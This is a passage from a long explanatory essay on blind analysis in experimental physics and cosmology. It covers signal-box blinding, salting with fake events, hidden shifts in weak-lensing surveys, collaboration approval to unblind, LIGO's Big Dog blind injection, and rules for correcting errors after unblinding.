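The box works best when physicists know where a signal would appear. A search for a new particle of unknown mass is harder to blind, because the signal could appear as a bump anywhere in the mass distribution. Roodman thinks such searches may be the most vulnerable to bias, and several bumps that once looked significant later proved to be artifacts.

In the search for the Higgs boson, physicists used earlier data to decide where to put the box. Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts* recounts that data collected at the Large Hadron Collider up to the end of 2011 hinted at a bump at about 125 GeV. When new data came in, the physicists closed off the range of masses around the bump. They used the remaining data to check that their model was accurate enough, then opened the box and applied the same model to the hidden range. They found the bump there, and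 it turned out to be the Higgs boson.

The 2011 hint showed the physicists where to look, but it also gave them a result to hope for. If the hint was a random fluctuation, there was no reason to expect new events to pile up at the same mass, so the new data could test it as long as nobody tuned the analysis on them. The search also suited blinding unusually well, because theory predicted the particle's properties for any given mass and the physicists could check their background model against data on both sides of the hidden range.

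### A background that exists only inside the box

The CDMSlite experiment shows what can go wrong when a problem is not visible in the surrounding data. It searched for dark matter with a very cold germanium crystal in the Soudan mine in Minnesota. A low-mass dark-matter particle that hit the crystal would deposit very little energy, so the signal would appear at the lowest energies the detector could measure. The second run lasted from February to November 2014, with a break in the summer to service the cooling system.

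In September, after the break, a new cluster of events appeared at 100 to 200 electronvolts, inside the signal region. Agnese, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *WIMP-Search Results from the Second CDMSlite Run*, located it in the outer part of the crystal near a connector. Dark matter should hit all parts of the crystal throughout the run, so the physicists concluded that the equipment was producing the events. They never found the exact source. For the second period, they tightened the cut that removes events near the crystal's edge. The rate at the lowest energies was still about ten times that of the first period, although both rates had large uncertainties.

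This analysis was not blind, so the physicists could see the cluster and investigate it. Loer argues that a box analysis would have hidden it, and he is right about any box that covers all low-energy events. A box limited to the inner crystal might have left part of the cluster visible, but to draw one, the physicists would have needed to know beforehand that position mattered.

With a closed box, the physicists would have discovered the cluster only at unblinding. They could then have published a weak limit based on events they knew to be spurious, or removed the events with a cut invented after seeing them. In the open analysis, they also chose the cut after seeing the events. *Low-Mass Dark Matter Search with CDMSlite* (2017) says that they chose it partly to remove the cluster, and removing events strengthens a limit. They defend the cut by saying that the cluster's position and timing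 gave them a reason to remove it that had nothing to do with the limit, and that they did not use its events to define their measure of position.

The physicists on an earlier experiment, CDMS II, hid their candidate events. When they later extended the search to lower energies, one version of the analysis, which used a neural network, returned a large number of candidates. *Improved WIMP-search reach of the CDMS II germanium data* (2015) attributes them to a kind of background event that had unexpectedly leaked through the cuts.

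Opening the box in stages reduces this risk. In the DarkSide-50 dark-matter search, physicists drew a box larger than the final search region and later opened its outer sections, first to study particular backgrounds and then to test their predictions. They also hid a few randomly chosen events from outside the box. *DarkSide-50 532-day Dark Matter Search with Low-Radioactivity Argon* (2018) explains that this kept analysts from working out how many real candidates remained as the cuts became stricter. They still would not have seen a background confined to the innermost region until the end.

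### Salting the data with fake events

Some dark-matter experiments leave the signal region open and secretly add fake signal events to it, a method called salting. Analysts can examine every event but don't know which are real, so they can notice a strange cluster or a noisy week without knowing the true number of candidates.

The LUX experiment, which used a tank of liquid xenon, began salting its data in December 2014. *Sub-GeV Dark Matter Searches and Electric Field Studies* (2019) describes how LUX added on the order of 100 fake events, made by patching together pulses from calibration data that the analysts had not seen. Someone outside the collaboration kept the times of the fake events. According to *Results from a search for dark matter in the complete LUX exposure* (2016), that person released the times only after the collaboration had settled its cuts, efficiencies and statistical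 models.

CDMSlite adopted salting for its third run, in 2015. *Search for low-mass dark matter with CDMSlite using a profile likelihood fit* (Agnese, Aralis and colleagues, 2018) explains that the analysts wanted to see all the events at every stage because instrumental noise, mostly from vibrations of the cooling system, produced many false events at a rate that changed over time. A program replaced a secret number of real events, between 280 and 840, with artificial ones and randomly chose the shape of the artificial events' energy distribution. One experienced volunteer checked that the artificial events looked realistic and then took no further part in the analysis.

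At unblinding, the analysts learned that the program had replaced 393 real events with fakes. The cuts had kept 105 of the fakes and 401 real events. The analysts removed the fakes, restored the originals and ran the final fits, which showed no sign of dark matter. They had known that some real events they hadn't seen would be restored, so they had less reason to fit their cuts closely to the events they could see.

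Salting mainly guards against adding cuts until the signal region is empty, since those cuts will also remove fake events that should have passed. Loer recommends secretly removing some real events as well, to guard against loosening cuts to save a signal. Neither step hides the individual events, so an analyst can still be biased against a particular one.

Fake signals can also test the people running an experiment. The ADMX experiment searches for axions, another candidate for dark matter, by tuning a metal cavity through a range of radio frequencies. Its operators see the data live and decide which signals to check again, so hiding events in a file afterwards would be too late. Loer describes a "Blindness Czar" who has fake signals fed directly into the cavity and reveals most of them only after the operators have listed their candidates. A rarer set stays secret until just before the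 operators lower the magnetic field to test whether a surviving signal is real.

The main difficulty with salting is making fake events that analysts cannot recognise, as *Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* (2021) warns. This requires a good understanding of the detector before the analysis starts. If analysts can tell the fake events from real ones, they are no longer blind. Loer reported in 2019 that the new detectors for SuperCDMS SNOLAB, the successor to the Soudan experiment, were not yet understood well enough for salting. The collaboration planned instead to open a quarter of the data for its earliest analysis and then discard that quarter.

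## Blinding the galaxy catalogues of weak-lensing surveys

Cosmologists who measure weak gravitational lensing have no signal region to close off. Light from a distant galaxy passes clumps of matter on its way to Earth, and their gravity bends it and slightly stretches the galaxy's image. This stretching, the shear, is far smaller than the natural variety of galaxy shapes, so nobody can see it in a single galaxy. But light from neighbouring galaxies passes much the same matter, so their images stretch in similar directions. Cosmologists multiply the measured shears of two galaxies and average the product over all pairs the same distance apart on the sky. This average, a two-point correlation function, grows with the amount of matter in the universe and with its clumpiness. Cosmologists usually combine the two in one number:

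$$S_8 = \sigma_8\sqrt{\frac{\Omega_m}{0.3}}$$

Here $\Omega_m$ is matter's share of the universe's energy, and $\sigma_8$ is the typical variation in the density of matter on a scale of roughly 40 million light-years.

The cosmic microwave background (CMB), light from the early universe, gives a separate prediction of $S_8$. Wright, Stölzner and colleagues (2025) point out in *KiDS-Legacy* that nearly all recent lensing surveys had found lower values. A real gap would mean that the standard model of cosmology is incomplete, and an analyst who knows the published values could steer towards or away from them.

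Every pair of galaxies contributes a little to the measurement of $S_8$, and the value does not appear as a bump in any plot of the data. Sellentin (2019), in *A blinding solution for inference from astronomical data*, adds that salting rarely works in astronomy, because people remember images of the sky and would notice the additions. Some of these datasets are also unique, so astronomers cannot always test a suspicious result on new data.

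The simplest alternative is a hidden offset on the final parameters, which supernova researchers introduced to cosmology in 2006. The Dark Energy Survey (DES) hid its parameters similarly in its first-year analysis. Muir, Bernstein and colleagues (2019), in *Blinding multiprobe cosmological experiments*, consider this weak protection, because someone can forget to run the blinding code or peek, and a theoretical curve plotted over the data can reveal the answer. They recommend altering the data at an earlier stage, where a welcome result is harder to recognise. They doubt that anyone can blind the pixels themselves without replacing the whole dataset with a simulation, although *Symmetry* reported that the team preparing for a large survey in Chile planned to distort its galaxy images.

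### Rescaling every shape

DES photographed about an eighth of the sky between 2013 and 2019. For the final analysis, which Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results*, describe, the team measured the shapes of 140 million galaxies and multiplied them all by one secret factor between 0.9 and 1.1. (Strictly, the factor multiplied a transformed version of each shape, which keeps very elongated galaxies within the possible range.)

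Suppose the factor is 1.05. Each correlation is a product of two shears, so the factor enters twice and raises the correlation by about 10%:

$$1.05 \times 1.05 = 1.1025$$

On large scales the correlation is proportional to $\sigma_8^2$, so the data look as if $\sigma_8$ were 5% higher. With $\Omega_m$ fixed, $S_8$ also rises by 5%. The DES team eventually measured $S_8 = 0.789 \pm 0.012$, and a 5% increase would make this 0.828, a shift of more than three times the error. On smaller scales, where gravity has amplified the clumps, the correlation grows faster than $\sigma_8^2$. If it grew as $\sigma_8^3$, the same change in the correlation would raise $S_8$ by only 3.3%, or 0.026, still about twice the error.

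The range of permitted factors is also wide enough that a single factor could close or double the gap between the DES result and the CMB value DES used for comparison. The CMB value is 0.836, about 6% above the DES result.

A null test checks a quantity that should be zero if the analysis is sound. Many null tests still work after the shapes are multiplied by a constant, because zero stays zero, but checks on the absolute size of the shapes do not. One null test checks that the shear of distant galaxies does not correlate with the blur that the telescope and atmosphere add to every image. If the team has not corrected for that blur, the correlation remains after rescaling and is about as significant as before, because the scatter in the shapes is multiplied by the same factor.

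The key is a single number that someone has to keep from the analysts. Anyone with an older catalogue of the same galaxies could estimate it by comparing the galaxy shapes in the two catalogues.

### Three catalogues, one of them true

The Kilo-Degree Survey (KiDS) gives its analysts three catalogues, the true one and two with systematic changes to the measured galaxy shapes that move $S_8$ by up to two standard deviations. The true catalogue is equally likely to give the highest, middle or lowest value. For KiDS-Legacy, the survey's final analysis, the team ran the whole analysis on all three catalogues and wrote the paper with three sets of results. Only the discussion and conclusions had to wait for unblinding.

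The method was put to a hard test when the data failed a check for B modes. Lensing stretches images in rings around a concentration of matter, or along spokes pointing towards an unusually empty region. It should produce almost none of the swirling patterns called B modes, so a clear B-mode signal means something else has distorted the shapes. The team required at least a 1% probability that the measured B modes were noise, and the probability for the first version of the catalogue was far lower.

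The previous KiDS data had passed, so the team first checked whether the new data failed only because the larger survey made the test more sensitive. But the new data also failed within the old survey's area. The team then worked backwards through the analysis and found no cause in the blur correction, the error estimates or the shape measurements. Eventually it checked how well repeated exposures of the same patch of sky lined up. The shape-measuring program assumes perfect alignment, but in some places the exposures were off by a fraction of an arcsecond.

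The team removed the areas where the misalignment exceeded 0.22 arcseconds, which covered 46.6 square degrees and contained about 4% of the galaxies. The B-mode probability rose to 4%, which passed the test. To check that the smaller sample had not merely weakened the test, the team also tried shuffled masks that removed the same amount of sky elsewhere, and the B modes remained significant.

Wright and colleagues complain that the blinding made this fault harder to find. A problem confined to one patch of sky is easy to miss in a correlation function that combines the whole survey, so the obvious step was to compare the new shapes directly with those in older KiDS catalogues. But that could also have revealed which of the blinded catalogues contained the true shapes.

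The analysts could still see how each possible mask changed the answer, because the tests came out much the same in all three catalogues. Before choosing the threshold, they plotted a parameter closely related to $S_8$ against the strictness of the mask. Anyone who wanted a higher or lower value could have used that plot to choose the mask, just as a g-2 analyst could have steered a hidden result if the blinding had not included a secret sign. The choice could have had little effect here, because the masks just strict enough to pass moved the result by at most 0.36 standard deviations.

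When the team unblinded, the true catalogue gave $S_8 = 0.815$, with an error of about 0.02. This was higher than in earlier KiDS analyses and 0.73 standard deviations from the value inferred from Planck satellite measurements of the CMB.

### Shifting the correlation functions

A survey that combines several kinds of measurement is harder to blind. DES uses three correlations: between galaxy shapes, between galaxy positions, and between the positions of nearby galaxies and the shapes of more distant ones. All three depend on the same cosmology, so altering one can make them look inconsistent with each other. Muir and colleagues could not find a change to the catalogue that kept the combined data valid, so they altered the correlations instead.

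Their method uses software that every survey needs anyway, which predicts each correlation for a given set of cosmological parameters $\Theta$. They choose a known reference set $\Theta_{\text{ref}}$ and a secret shift $\Delta\Theta$, and add the difference between the two predictions to each measured value $\hat d_i$:

$$\hat d_i^{\,\text{hidden}} = \hat d_i + d_i(\Theta_{\text{ref}} + \Delta\Theta) - d_i(\Theta_{\text{ref}})$$

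If the predicted value is 100 for the reference universe and 110 for the shifted one, a measurement of 97 becomes 107. Both values are 3 below their respective predictions, so the shift preserves random scatter and mistakes in the data.

This works exactly only if the true universe matches the reference or the predictions change linearly with the parameters. Suppose the reference $S_8$ is 0.80, the true value is 0.76 and the secret shift is +0.04, so the blinded data should give 0.80. A correlation that grows as the square of $S_8$ would give 0.802, and one that grows as the cube would give 0.804. Blinding has introduced a disagreement of 0.002 between them. That is small compared with the DES error of 0.012, and on simulated DES data Muir and colleagues found that the method barely worsened the fit between data and theory.

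Null tests still work after blinding. If theory predicts zero for some quantity whatever the cosmology, both predictions are zero and the formula adds nothing. Comparisons between the different correlations also still work, but only for the cosmological models that the team has decided to allow. Muir and colleagues give the example of comparing near and distant supernovae. A mismatch between the two means an error if the assumed model is right, but it can occur without any error if the model is wrong. Astronomers in effect discovered dark energy through a mismatch of this kind. A team therefore has to decide in advance which disagreements it will treat as mistakes and which as results.

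Anyone who knows $\Delta\Theta$ can undo the shift with the survey's prediction code. An analyst who has the true catalogue can compute the true correlations with standard software, without knowing $\Delta\Theta$. Comparing the shifted correlations with the survey's earlier published ones could also give a rough idea of the shift.

### Hiding the answer in the error estimates

Sellentin leaves the data alone and alters the covariance matrix, the table that records the uncertainty of each data point and how strongly the errors of different points go together. The fitting program uses this table to decide how much weight each point gets. For data $x$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best-fitting parameters are approximately

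$$\hat\theta = (X^{T}\Sigma^{-1}X)^{-1}X^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\left[x - \mu(\theta_I) + X\theta_I\right]$$

where $\mu(\theta_I)$ is the prediction at some starting guess $\theta_I$, and $X$ lists how much each prediction changes when a parameter changes. A different $\Sigma$ gives a different answer from the same data.

Two measurements of the same quantity, 0.77 ± 0.02 and 0.82 ± 0.03, are enough to show the effect. If their errors are independent, the first measurement gets 69% of the weight and the best combined value is 0.785. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, with the data and error bars unchanged, the first measurement gets 93% of the weight and the combined value drops to 0.773.

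Because a real survey has hundreds of data points, many different matrices produce the same shift. The person doing the blinding can choose one that leaves all the familiar error bars unchanged. Sellentin's algorithm also includes an encryption step so that others cannot trace the change. She tried it on an earlier KiDS dataset, holding the other cosmological parameters fixed. The best fit moved from an $S_8$ of about 0.68 to about 0.72, or 1.5 standard deviations, and the plots before and after look almost identical.

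The demonstration also shows that an honest mistake in the matrix would have the same effect. Sellentin found no direct evidence of such a mistake in the KiDS data, but calculated that misjudging some correlations between the most distant galaxies and the nearer ones could easily have produced the survey's well-known disagreement with Planck.

Her full scheme divides the key among three people. One can alter the data, another the theoretical predictions and the third the covariance matrix. Each knows only their own alteration, and the other researchers know none of the three.

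If the team alters only the covariance matrix, all the plots and measured correlations are genuine, so analysts can look for faults in the true data. Tests that use the matrix to judge whether a deviation is significant are less safe. Muir and colleagues questioned whether all of them would give the same result, because the altered matrix depends on the observed data. The method also assumes that only the person blinding the matrix can run the code that computes it. This is hard to ensure now that the KiDS team has made its covariance code public, since an analyst could calculate a true matrix and use it to fit the true data. Neither KiDS-Legacy nor the final DES analysis used this method.

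### The final DES analysis

The DES team combined three layers of blinding and removed them one at a time. It kept the rescaled shapes until the catalogue had passed its null tests. It then worked with correlations shifted by the method of Muir and colleagues, and settled every choice of measurement and astrophysical model before removing the shift. Finally, it fitted the true data while the software hid the cosmological parameters, so the team could check how well the model fitted and whether the different correlations agreed without seeing the value of $S_8$.

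Several tests failed at this last stage. The team had sorted the nine million galaxies whose positions it used into six groups by distance. The fit was pushing the second group's estimated distances towards the edge of what the calibration allowed. The team reviewed most of its pipeline and repeated the blind fit three times without finding the exact cause. It then dropped all data involving this group, about 1.3 million galaxies, and the remaining data passed.

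Throwing out data that disagree with the model is the kind of decision that made the split A2 meson look real. The DES team was better protected because it could not see which way the cut would move $S_8$ and had a detailed plan, written in advance, for making such decisions. After unblinding, Abbott and colleagues confirmed that leaving the group out had not meaningfully changed the result or its precision. But the cause is still unknown, and a weaker version of the same fault in the other groups could have passed the tests.

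The table compares the results with those of a third survey, Hyper Suprime-Cam (HSC), which covered a much smaller area of sky.

| | $S_8$ |
|---|---|
| DES Year 6, all three correlations | 0.789 ± 0.012 |
| DES Year 6, galaxy shapes only | 0.783 (+0.019, −0.015) |
| KiDS-Legacy, galaxy shapes only | 0.815 (+0.016, −0.021) |
| HSC Year 3, all three correlations | 0.780 (+0.029, −0.030) |
| CMB, three experiments combined | 0.836 (+0.012, −0.013) |

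The three surveys agree within their errors. The combined DES result is 2.6 standard deviations below the CMB value in $S_8$ alone, and differs from the CMB result by 1.8 when all the parameters are compared together. Abbott and colleagues report both figures and treat anything under three as good enough agreement to combine the datasets. KiDS-Legacy shows no significant gap. After these two blind analyses, the old disagreement with the CMB is weaker in KiDS and unresolved in DES.

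## Who decides that a result may be unblinded

Analysts are badly placed to judge whether their own blind analysis is ready, because they have often spent years on it and want to see the answer. At ATLAS and CMS, which each have more than 3,000 physicists, they need their colleagues' permission to unblind the result. Nearly every member signs every paper, so even people who did none of the work have a reason to check it.

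### The path through ATLAS

ATLAS divides its physicists into working groups by subject. Each group has conveners, whom the collaboration usually appoints for two years. *A continuous integration and web framework* (Araque Espinosa, Baldi Levcovitz and colleagues, 2020) describes how a paper begins. Physicists form an analysis team, the group's conveners oversee it, and the team submits its goals for approval. A convener then requests an editorial board, and the chair of the Publication Committee appoints its members. The board reviews the analysis and decides whether it is worth publishing in the proposed form.

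Reviewers work mainly from the internal note, which any ATLAS member can read. According to *Experimental HEP Analyses*, an undated set of ATLAS training slides, the note should be detailed enough for someone else to repeat the analysis, down to filenames and software versions. The slides describe permission to unblind as part of the approval procedure. They also list deciding on analysis approval among the duties of the physics coordinators, who direct all the physics groups.

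The team sends its draft paper to the whole collaboration twice. It discusses the first round of comments at an approval meeting, and a closure meeting after the second round ends the editing. The Publication Committee chair then signs off on the paper, followed by the Spokesperson, who is responsible for the scientific quality of all ATLAS publications.

### The path through CMS

CMS describes its procedure in a shortened version of a 2011 article, so some details may have changed. Physicists present a proposal to the conveners of a working group. If the conveners accept it, the topic goes into a database where any member can see who is working on what and ask to join.

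When the conveners are satisfied with the team's progress, they hold a pre-approval meeting. The team must make its analysis available to all members at least a week beforehand. An Analysis Review Committee, usually three people, then takes over responsibility from the working group. Once the team has answered everyone's questions, it gives an approval talk. CMS announces the talk two weeks in advance and freezes the documentation on the same day, so members can read a fixed version. After the talk, the committee either recommends approval or asks for more work.

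SPRACE's *CMS Physics Analysis*, a guide from a Brazilian group, separates this approval of the physics from approval of the publication. For publication approval, everyone who will sign the paper can comment on the draft, and the committee and authors go through the whole text together at a "Final Reading".

None of these steps is labelled as the unblinding, but CMS described when it happens in a separate explanation written about a decade after the Higgs discovery. At least two independent teams usually carry out each analysis. If they get similar results in the background regions, the wider collaboration signs off and the physicists unblind the analysis by opening the signal region. The collaboration then examines the result again before making it public.

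| | ATLAS | CMS |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewers | Publication Committee chair | Publication Committee chair and Physics Coordinator |
| When the reviewers start | At the launch of the paper | Around pre-approval |
| What must come before unblinding | Permission during the approval procedure | Agreement between teams on the background, then a wider sign-off |
| What the whole collaboration reads | The draft paper, in two rounds | The frozen documentation, then the draft paper |
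| Who gives the last approval | Spokesperson or a delegate | Publication Committee |

An ATLAS editorial board can influence an analysis from the beginning, while a CMS committee sees it later, with less prior involvement. CMS's use of a second team matters more for blinding, because a reviewer reading a note can easily miss a mistake that a second team would find by doing the work.

### What reviewers should ask for

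Roodman recounts that BABAR's teams unblinded a result only when a wider analysis group or an internal review committee was satisfied. Holding the review while the analysis was still blind helped, because reviewers can be biased too and may ask fewer questions about a result they like.

In its public explanation, CMS gives agreement in the background regions as its test for unblinding. The other conditions worth requiring follow from the ways blind analyses fail.

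Reviewers should first see the background estimate tested in validation regions, and they need to decide beforehand how much disagreement they will accept. Suppose an analysis has ten independent validation regions and the reviewers require every count to fall within two standard deviations of its prediction. A perfectly sound analysis passes each test about 95.4% of the time, so its chance of failing at least one is

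$$1 - 0.954^{10} \approx 0.38$$

A team that fails may adjust its background model until all ten regions pass, which is the kind of tuning blinding should prevent. A better rule allows an occasional miss but flags several misses in the same direction.

The fit also has to be stable. It should give the same answer from different starting values, and it should not push any parameter to the edge of its allowed range. The DES fit did that with one group of galaxies. Reviewers can also ask how well the fit recovers fake signals. Suppose a team adds ten signal events to each of 400 simulated datasets, and the fit finds 9.4 on average, with individual results scattered by about 4. The average is uncertain by only $4/\sqrt{400} = 0.2$, so the shortfall of 0.6 is probably a real bias, though it is too small to detect in a single dataset with that much scatter.

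The team should finish estimating its systematic uncertainties before unblinding, because their size can determine whether a result counts as a discovery. If a measurement is 3 units from the expected value with a statistical error of 1, the discrepancy is three standard deviations. Adding a systematic error of 1 reduces it to $3/\sqrt{1^2+1^2} = 2.1$. It might be defensible either to include the extra error or to leave it out, but an analyst who decides after seeing the result is choosing the conclusion.

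Finally, reviewers need a written rule for what happens after unblinding. The ATLAS slides advise against changing the analysis strategy at that point without a strong reason, such as a bug. *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics* (2021) recommends the stricter rule of publishing the result whatever it is, with no further manipulation of the data. It also recommends that competing teams unblind at the same moment, so that no team's result can influence another's. A rule that forbids all changes will be hard to keep if someone finds an obvious bug, so the plan should specify which corrections are allowed and who approves them.

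### Permission to look and the ability to look

ATLAS's publishing software restricts a paper's files to the people working on the paper, the conveners and the staff of the Physics Office, which supports the publication process. The software also allows only authorised staff to move a draft into the protected version that goes to a journal.

The hidden data are usually not locked. In large collider experiments, all members share the reconstructed data, as *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* explains. CMS says that the data in the signal region remain part of the dataset, and "you just don't peek at this region" while adjusting the cuts. Approval to unblind therefore normally gives a team permission to look at data it could already open. These are general descriptions, and particular analyses may have tighter controls.

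A review committee can check that the analysis matches the documented plan, but it can't confirm that nobody looked at the result before unblinding. A second team makes it harder for one analyst to influence the result unnoticed.

The STAR experiment at Brookhaven tried to keep the data themselves from the analysts. *Methods for a blind analysis of isobar data* (Adam, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2019) describes how. To hide the result, STAR concealed which of the collisions recorded in 2018 were between ruthenium nuclei and which were between zirconium nuclei. Both kinds of nucleus contain 96 protons and neutrons, but ruthenium has four more protons, so its collisions produce a stronger magnetic field. The physicists were looking for an electric current along that field, and they expected the current to change their measurement by only about 3% between the two kinds of collision.

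The analysts first received files that mixed the two kinds together. They used these to check the data and tune their code, which they then stored in a repository. Next they received files that each contained only one kind, with its identity disguised, and could correct only for changes in the detector from one half-hour run to the next. They stored the code again, so that others could see what had changed, and only then ran it on the labelled data. They had first rehearsed this procedure on data from collisions of gold nuclei.

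Restricting access excludes some of the analysts who understand the detector best. The people who calibrated STAR's detector needed to know which nuclei were colliding, so they could not take part in the blind analyses. Restricting access would be harder still at ATLAS and CMS, because hundreds of teams use the same data for different purposes, and one team's signal region may be another's control region.

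### LIGO's envelope

LIGO tested its whole review process with a fake discovery. Its two detectors, at Hanford in Washington state and Livingston in Louisiana, use lasers to measure the tiny distortions of space that a passing gravitational wave causes. In 2010 nobody had detected such a wave directly. LIGO and Virgo, a similar detector in Italy, agreed that a few trusted members could secretly add fake signals during their 2009–2010 run. These members might add none, one or several, and would put a record of what they had done in an envelope for the collaborations to open when the searches were complete.

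On 16 September 2010, the analysis picked up a strong signal within about a minute of its arrival. Its frequency rose as physicists expected from two very dense objects spiralling into each other. The scientists on duty knew it might be fake but treated it as real, and alerted telescopes that could look for a flash of light. They named it the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major. *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections*, from LIGO's public data archive (GWOSC), lists it as the last of six blind injections and injection tests in that run.

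*The Big Dog “GW event”!* (Fairhurst, 2012) reports a signal about 15 times the noise level at Hanford and 10 times at Livingston. To find out how often noise alone could produce matching signals at both sites, the analysts shifted one detector's data in time relative to the other's. A real gravitational wave reaches both sites within about 10 milliseconds, so any match after a longer shift must be accidental. After repeating this with many different shifts, they estimated that noise would produce an event this strong less than once in 7,000 years.

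When the candidate is loud, this method can count part of it as background, because after a shift the candidate's signal in one detector can line up with ordinary noise in the other. Weinstein (2017), in *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO*, calls these false matches "little dogs". Leaving them in overestimates the background if the candidate is real. Taking them out means changing the background estimate because of an event the analysts have already seen. Weinstein knows of no right answer and recommends calculating the background both ways, as Fairhurst's talk does for the Big Dog.

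A second search looked for any burst of energy without assuming the shape of a merger signal. Its analysts estimated that noise would produce a similar event once every 3.27 years (Hayama 2011). The threshold for claiming a detection was once every eight years, so they did not claim one. It is a good sign that they kept to this rule when everybody already knew that the other search had found something extraordinary.

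Hundreds of scientists looked for faults in the detectors that could explain the signal and found none. They wrote a paper announcing evidence for the first direct detection, and an independent Detection Committee checked it. The members then voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce. On 14 March 2011, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal was fake.

The paper had the time and general form of the signal right, but it described two black holes, while the injection team had intended a black hole and a neutron star, and the intended position was nowhere near Canis Major. Within hours the scientists traced both differences to the injection software, which had used an outdated model of the signal and added the signal to one detector with the wrong sign. When they allowed for these errors, the analysis recovered the correct properties.

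The exercise showed that the reviewers could recognise a good signal and agree to announce it, but not that they would reject a bad one, such as a rare fault that looked like a merger. One success is also weak evidence of how often the process would work, because a process that missed three out of ten such signals would still have had a 70% chance of passing this test.

Weinstein puts more weight on two other benefits. The collaboration had to agree for the first time on how much evidence a detection required. The possibility that the signal was planted also gave everyone a reason to question their own view, whether they were dreaming of a Nobel Prize or had assumed the signal was fake.

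LIGO's analysts could see the Big Dog signal from the start, and the envelope hid only where it had come from, so the exercise did not test permission to unblind. Weinstein concedes that LIGO's searches are not strictly blind, because any light from a merger fades quickly and astronomers need an alert within minutes. LIGO took about ten days to gather enough data to estimate the background for a very strong claim. It fixes its tuning before the full search, but by then people may already have seen the alert.

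### Delay and routine approval

The Big Dog occupied the team for six months, from its appearance to the opening of the envelope. A participant wrote in Nautilus that the team "teetered between exhilaration and exhaustion" while wondering whether it was all a joke. When LIGO detected its first real wave in September 2015, members were told that nobody had injected a signal, but they still searched the injection records before they believed it.

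Ordinary reviews also take time. The notice periods at CMS alone add up to three weeks, not counting the time a team needs to answer questions. *Analysis Review Process Proposal and Discussion* (Armstrong, 2026) reports that members of CLAS, a smaller collaboration at Jefferson Lab in Virginia, raised concerns about the speed of review committees. Some of this delay is worth accepting, because a team can correct a mistake before unblinding without anyone suspecting that it did so to change the answer.

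Deadlines put pressure on reviewers to approve unblinding. *A Brief History for the Search and Discovery of the Higgs Particle* (2014) recounts that physicists in the Higgs search had scheduled the unblinding for June 2012. A set date helps teams finish, but it also makes a reviewer who asks for another month unpopular.

Treating silence as approval limits delay, but it would be a bad rule for unblinding because analysts can't forget a result they have seen. CERN's experimental physics department uses this rule for its own check on papers, so the authors may publish if nobody communicates a decision in time. That is reasonable for a paper that a large collaboration has already reviewed, since a journal can still ask for changes.

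Approval can become routine even when everybody has to vote. When thousands of members may comment, each can assume that someone else has read the note carefully. CMS acknowledges that not everyone reads all the documentation, though it considers the scrutiny sufficient. A collaboration could check whether approval has become routine by recording how often reviewers refuse or postpone an unblinding, and what they find when they do. It could also borrow LIGO's idea and occasionally give reviewers an analysis containing a deliberate mistake, to test whether they refuse to approve it.

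## When an error is found after unblinding

Reviewers can approve an unblinding and miss a bug that somebody finds a week later. If the analysts fix it, they are changing the analysis after seeing the result, which blinding was meant to prevent, but if they leave it, they publish a number they know is wrong. Under Oser's definition of blind analysis, the team commits in advance to publish whatever result it gets at unblinding, but may still correct a mistake.

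The correction itself may be beyond dispute, as when a sign is wrong, but bias enters through the decisions to start and stop looking for mistakes.

### Four rules for late changes

The strictest rule is to publish the blind result unchanged. *Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Results* (2023) records that the team resolved to publish its results whatever they were, not to change its method after unblinding, and to label anything it calculated later. Similarly, the Irvine group that tested Newton's law of gravity published its original result, and later published improvements it had made to the analysis after learning the hidden mass. This rule prevents researchers from adjusting the blind result toward an answer they prefer. The drawback is that a team may publish a number it no longer believes, and some readers will never see the later paper.

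A team can instead correct the result and report both values. For its first-year study of galaxy clusters, the DES team promised to report the results it obtained immediately after unblinding and to put any later analyses in a separate section. According to *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (2020), the team found that it needed no later analyses. Reporting both values shows readers how far and in which direction the correction moved the result. If a research agent changed its code after unblinding, a harness could save both values automatically. But somebody would still have to choose which value goes in the abstract after seeing both.

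The choice can matter a great deal in a search for rare events. Suppose physicists open a signal box and find three events, all from a noisy component that a standard cut would have removed if anyone had remembered to apply it. If they keep the events and subtract no background, the 90% upper limit on the average number of signal events is the $\mu$ that solves

$$e^{-\mu}\left(1+\mu+\frac{\mu^2}{2}+\frac{\mu^3}{6}\right) = 0.10$$

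which is 6.7. If they apply the forgotten cut, the box is empty and the limit is 2.3, almost three times stronger. Klein and Roodman allow either course, but physicists who apply the cut must also assess how adding it late affects the statistics. They advise experiments to choose between the two beforehand, and to state in the paper which cuts they added after unblinding.

A third rule allows only corrections that any competent analyst would accept, whatever their effect on the answer. DES did this in a first-year paper on alternatives to the standard cosmological model. After unblinding, the team noticed that it had loaded the wrong file of Planck satellite data for one of the models and reran the fits with the right file. *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (2018) reports that the limits on the model's parameters barely changed, but that the evidence ratio, which compares how well two models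 explain the data, did change. A team therefore has to check every number in the paper before saying that a correction made no difference.

Analysts of UNIONS, a lensing survey of the northern sky, also found a bug after unblinding, in the code that estimates the average error in the galaxies' distances. They reran the fit with the right value, and *UNIONS-3500 Weak Lensing* (2026) argues that this could not have introduced confirmation bias, because they changed nothing else in the analysis. That is a good defence of the correction, but it doesn't cover the search that led to it. If the team would have looked less hard after a more welcome result, they could have missed the bug.

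The rule also has to distinguish errors from improvements, and most changes are borderline. One way to decide is to describe the proposed change to a colleague who has not seen the result or the change's effect on it, and ask whether the old version was wrong.

The last option is to blind the analysis again. DES did this when it used supernovae, exploding stars whose brightness reveals their distance, to measure $w$, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density. This ratio is −1 if dark energy is the same everywhere and never changes. The team unblinded in January 2018 to present preliminary results at a conference, then restored the blinding and made several changes, which *First Cosmology Results Using Type Ia Supernovae From the Dark Energy Survey* (2018) lists. It had mistakenly left out the atmosphere's absorption of light when calculating what the camera's filters let through.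 It fixed that, retuned its simulations of measurement errors, improved its library of host galaxies and added several sources of uncertainty. When it unblinded again, $w$ had risen by 0.024 and the total uncertainty had grown from 0.057 to 0.059.

Blinding the analysis again lets a team fix every error it has found without seeing how the fixes change the result. This takes time, and the second blinding is weaker than the first because the analysts remember the value they saw. They could even work out the new offset by running the old code with it and subtracting the old result from the output. The second blinding therefore relies on their restraint, unless someone else holds the old code or runs the fits.

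### KTeV's result after the offset came off

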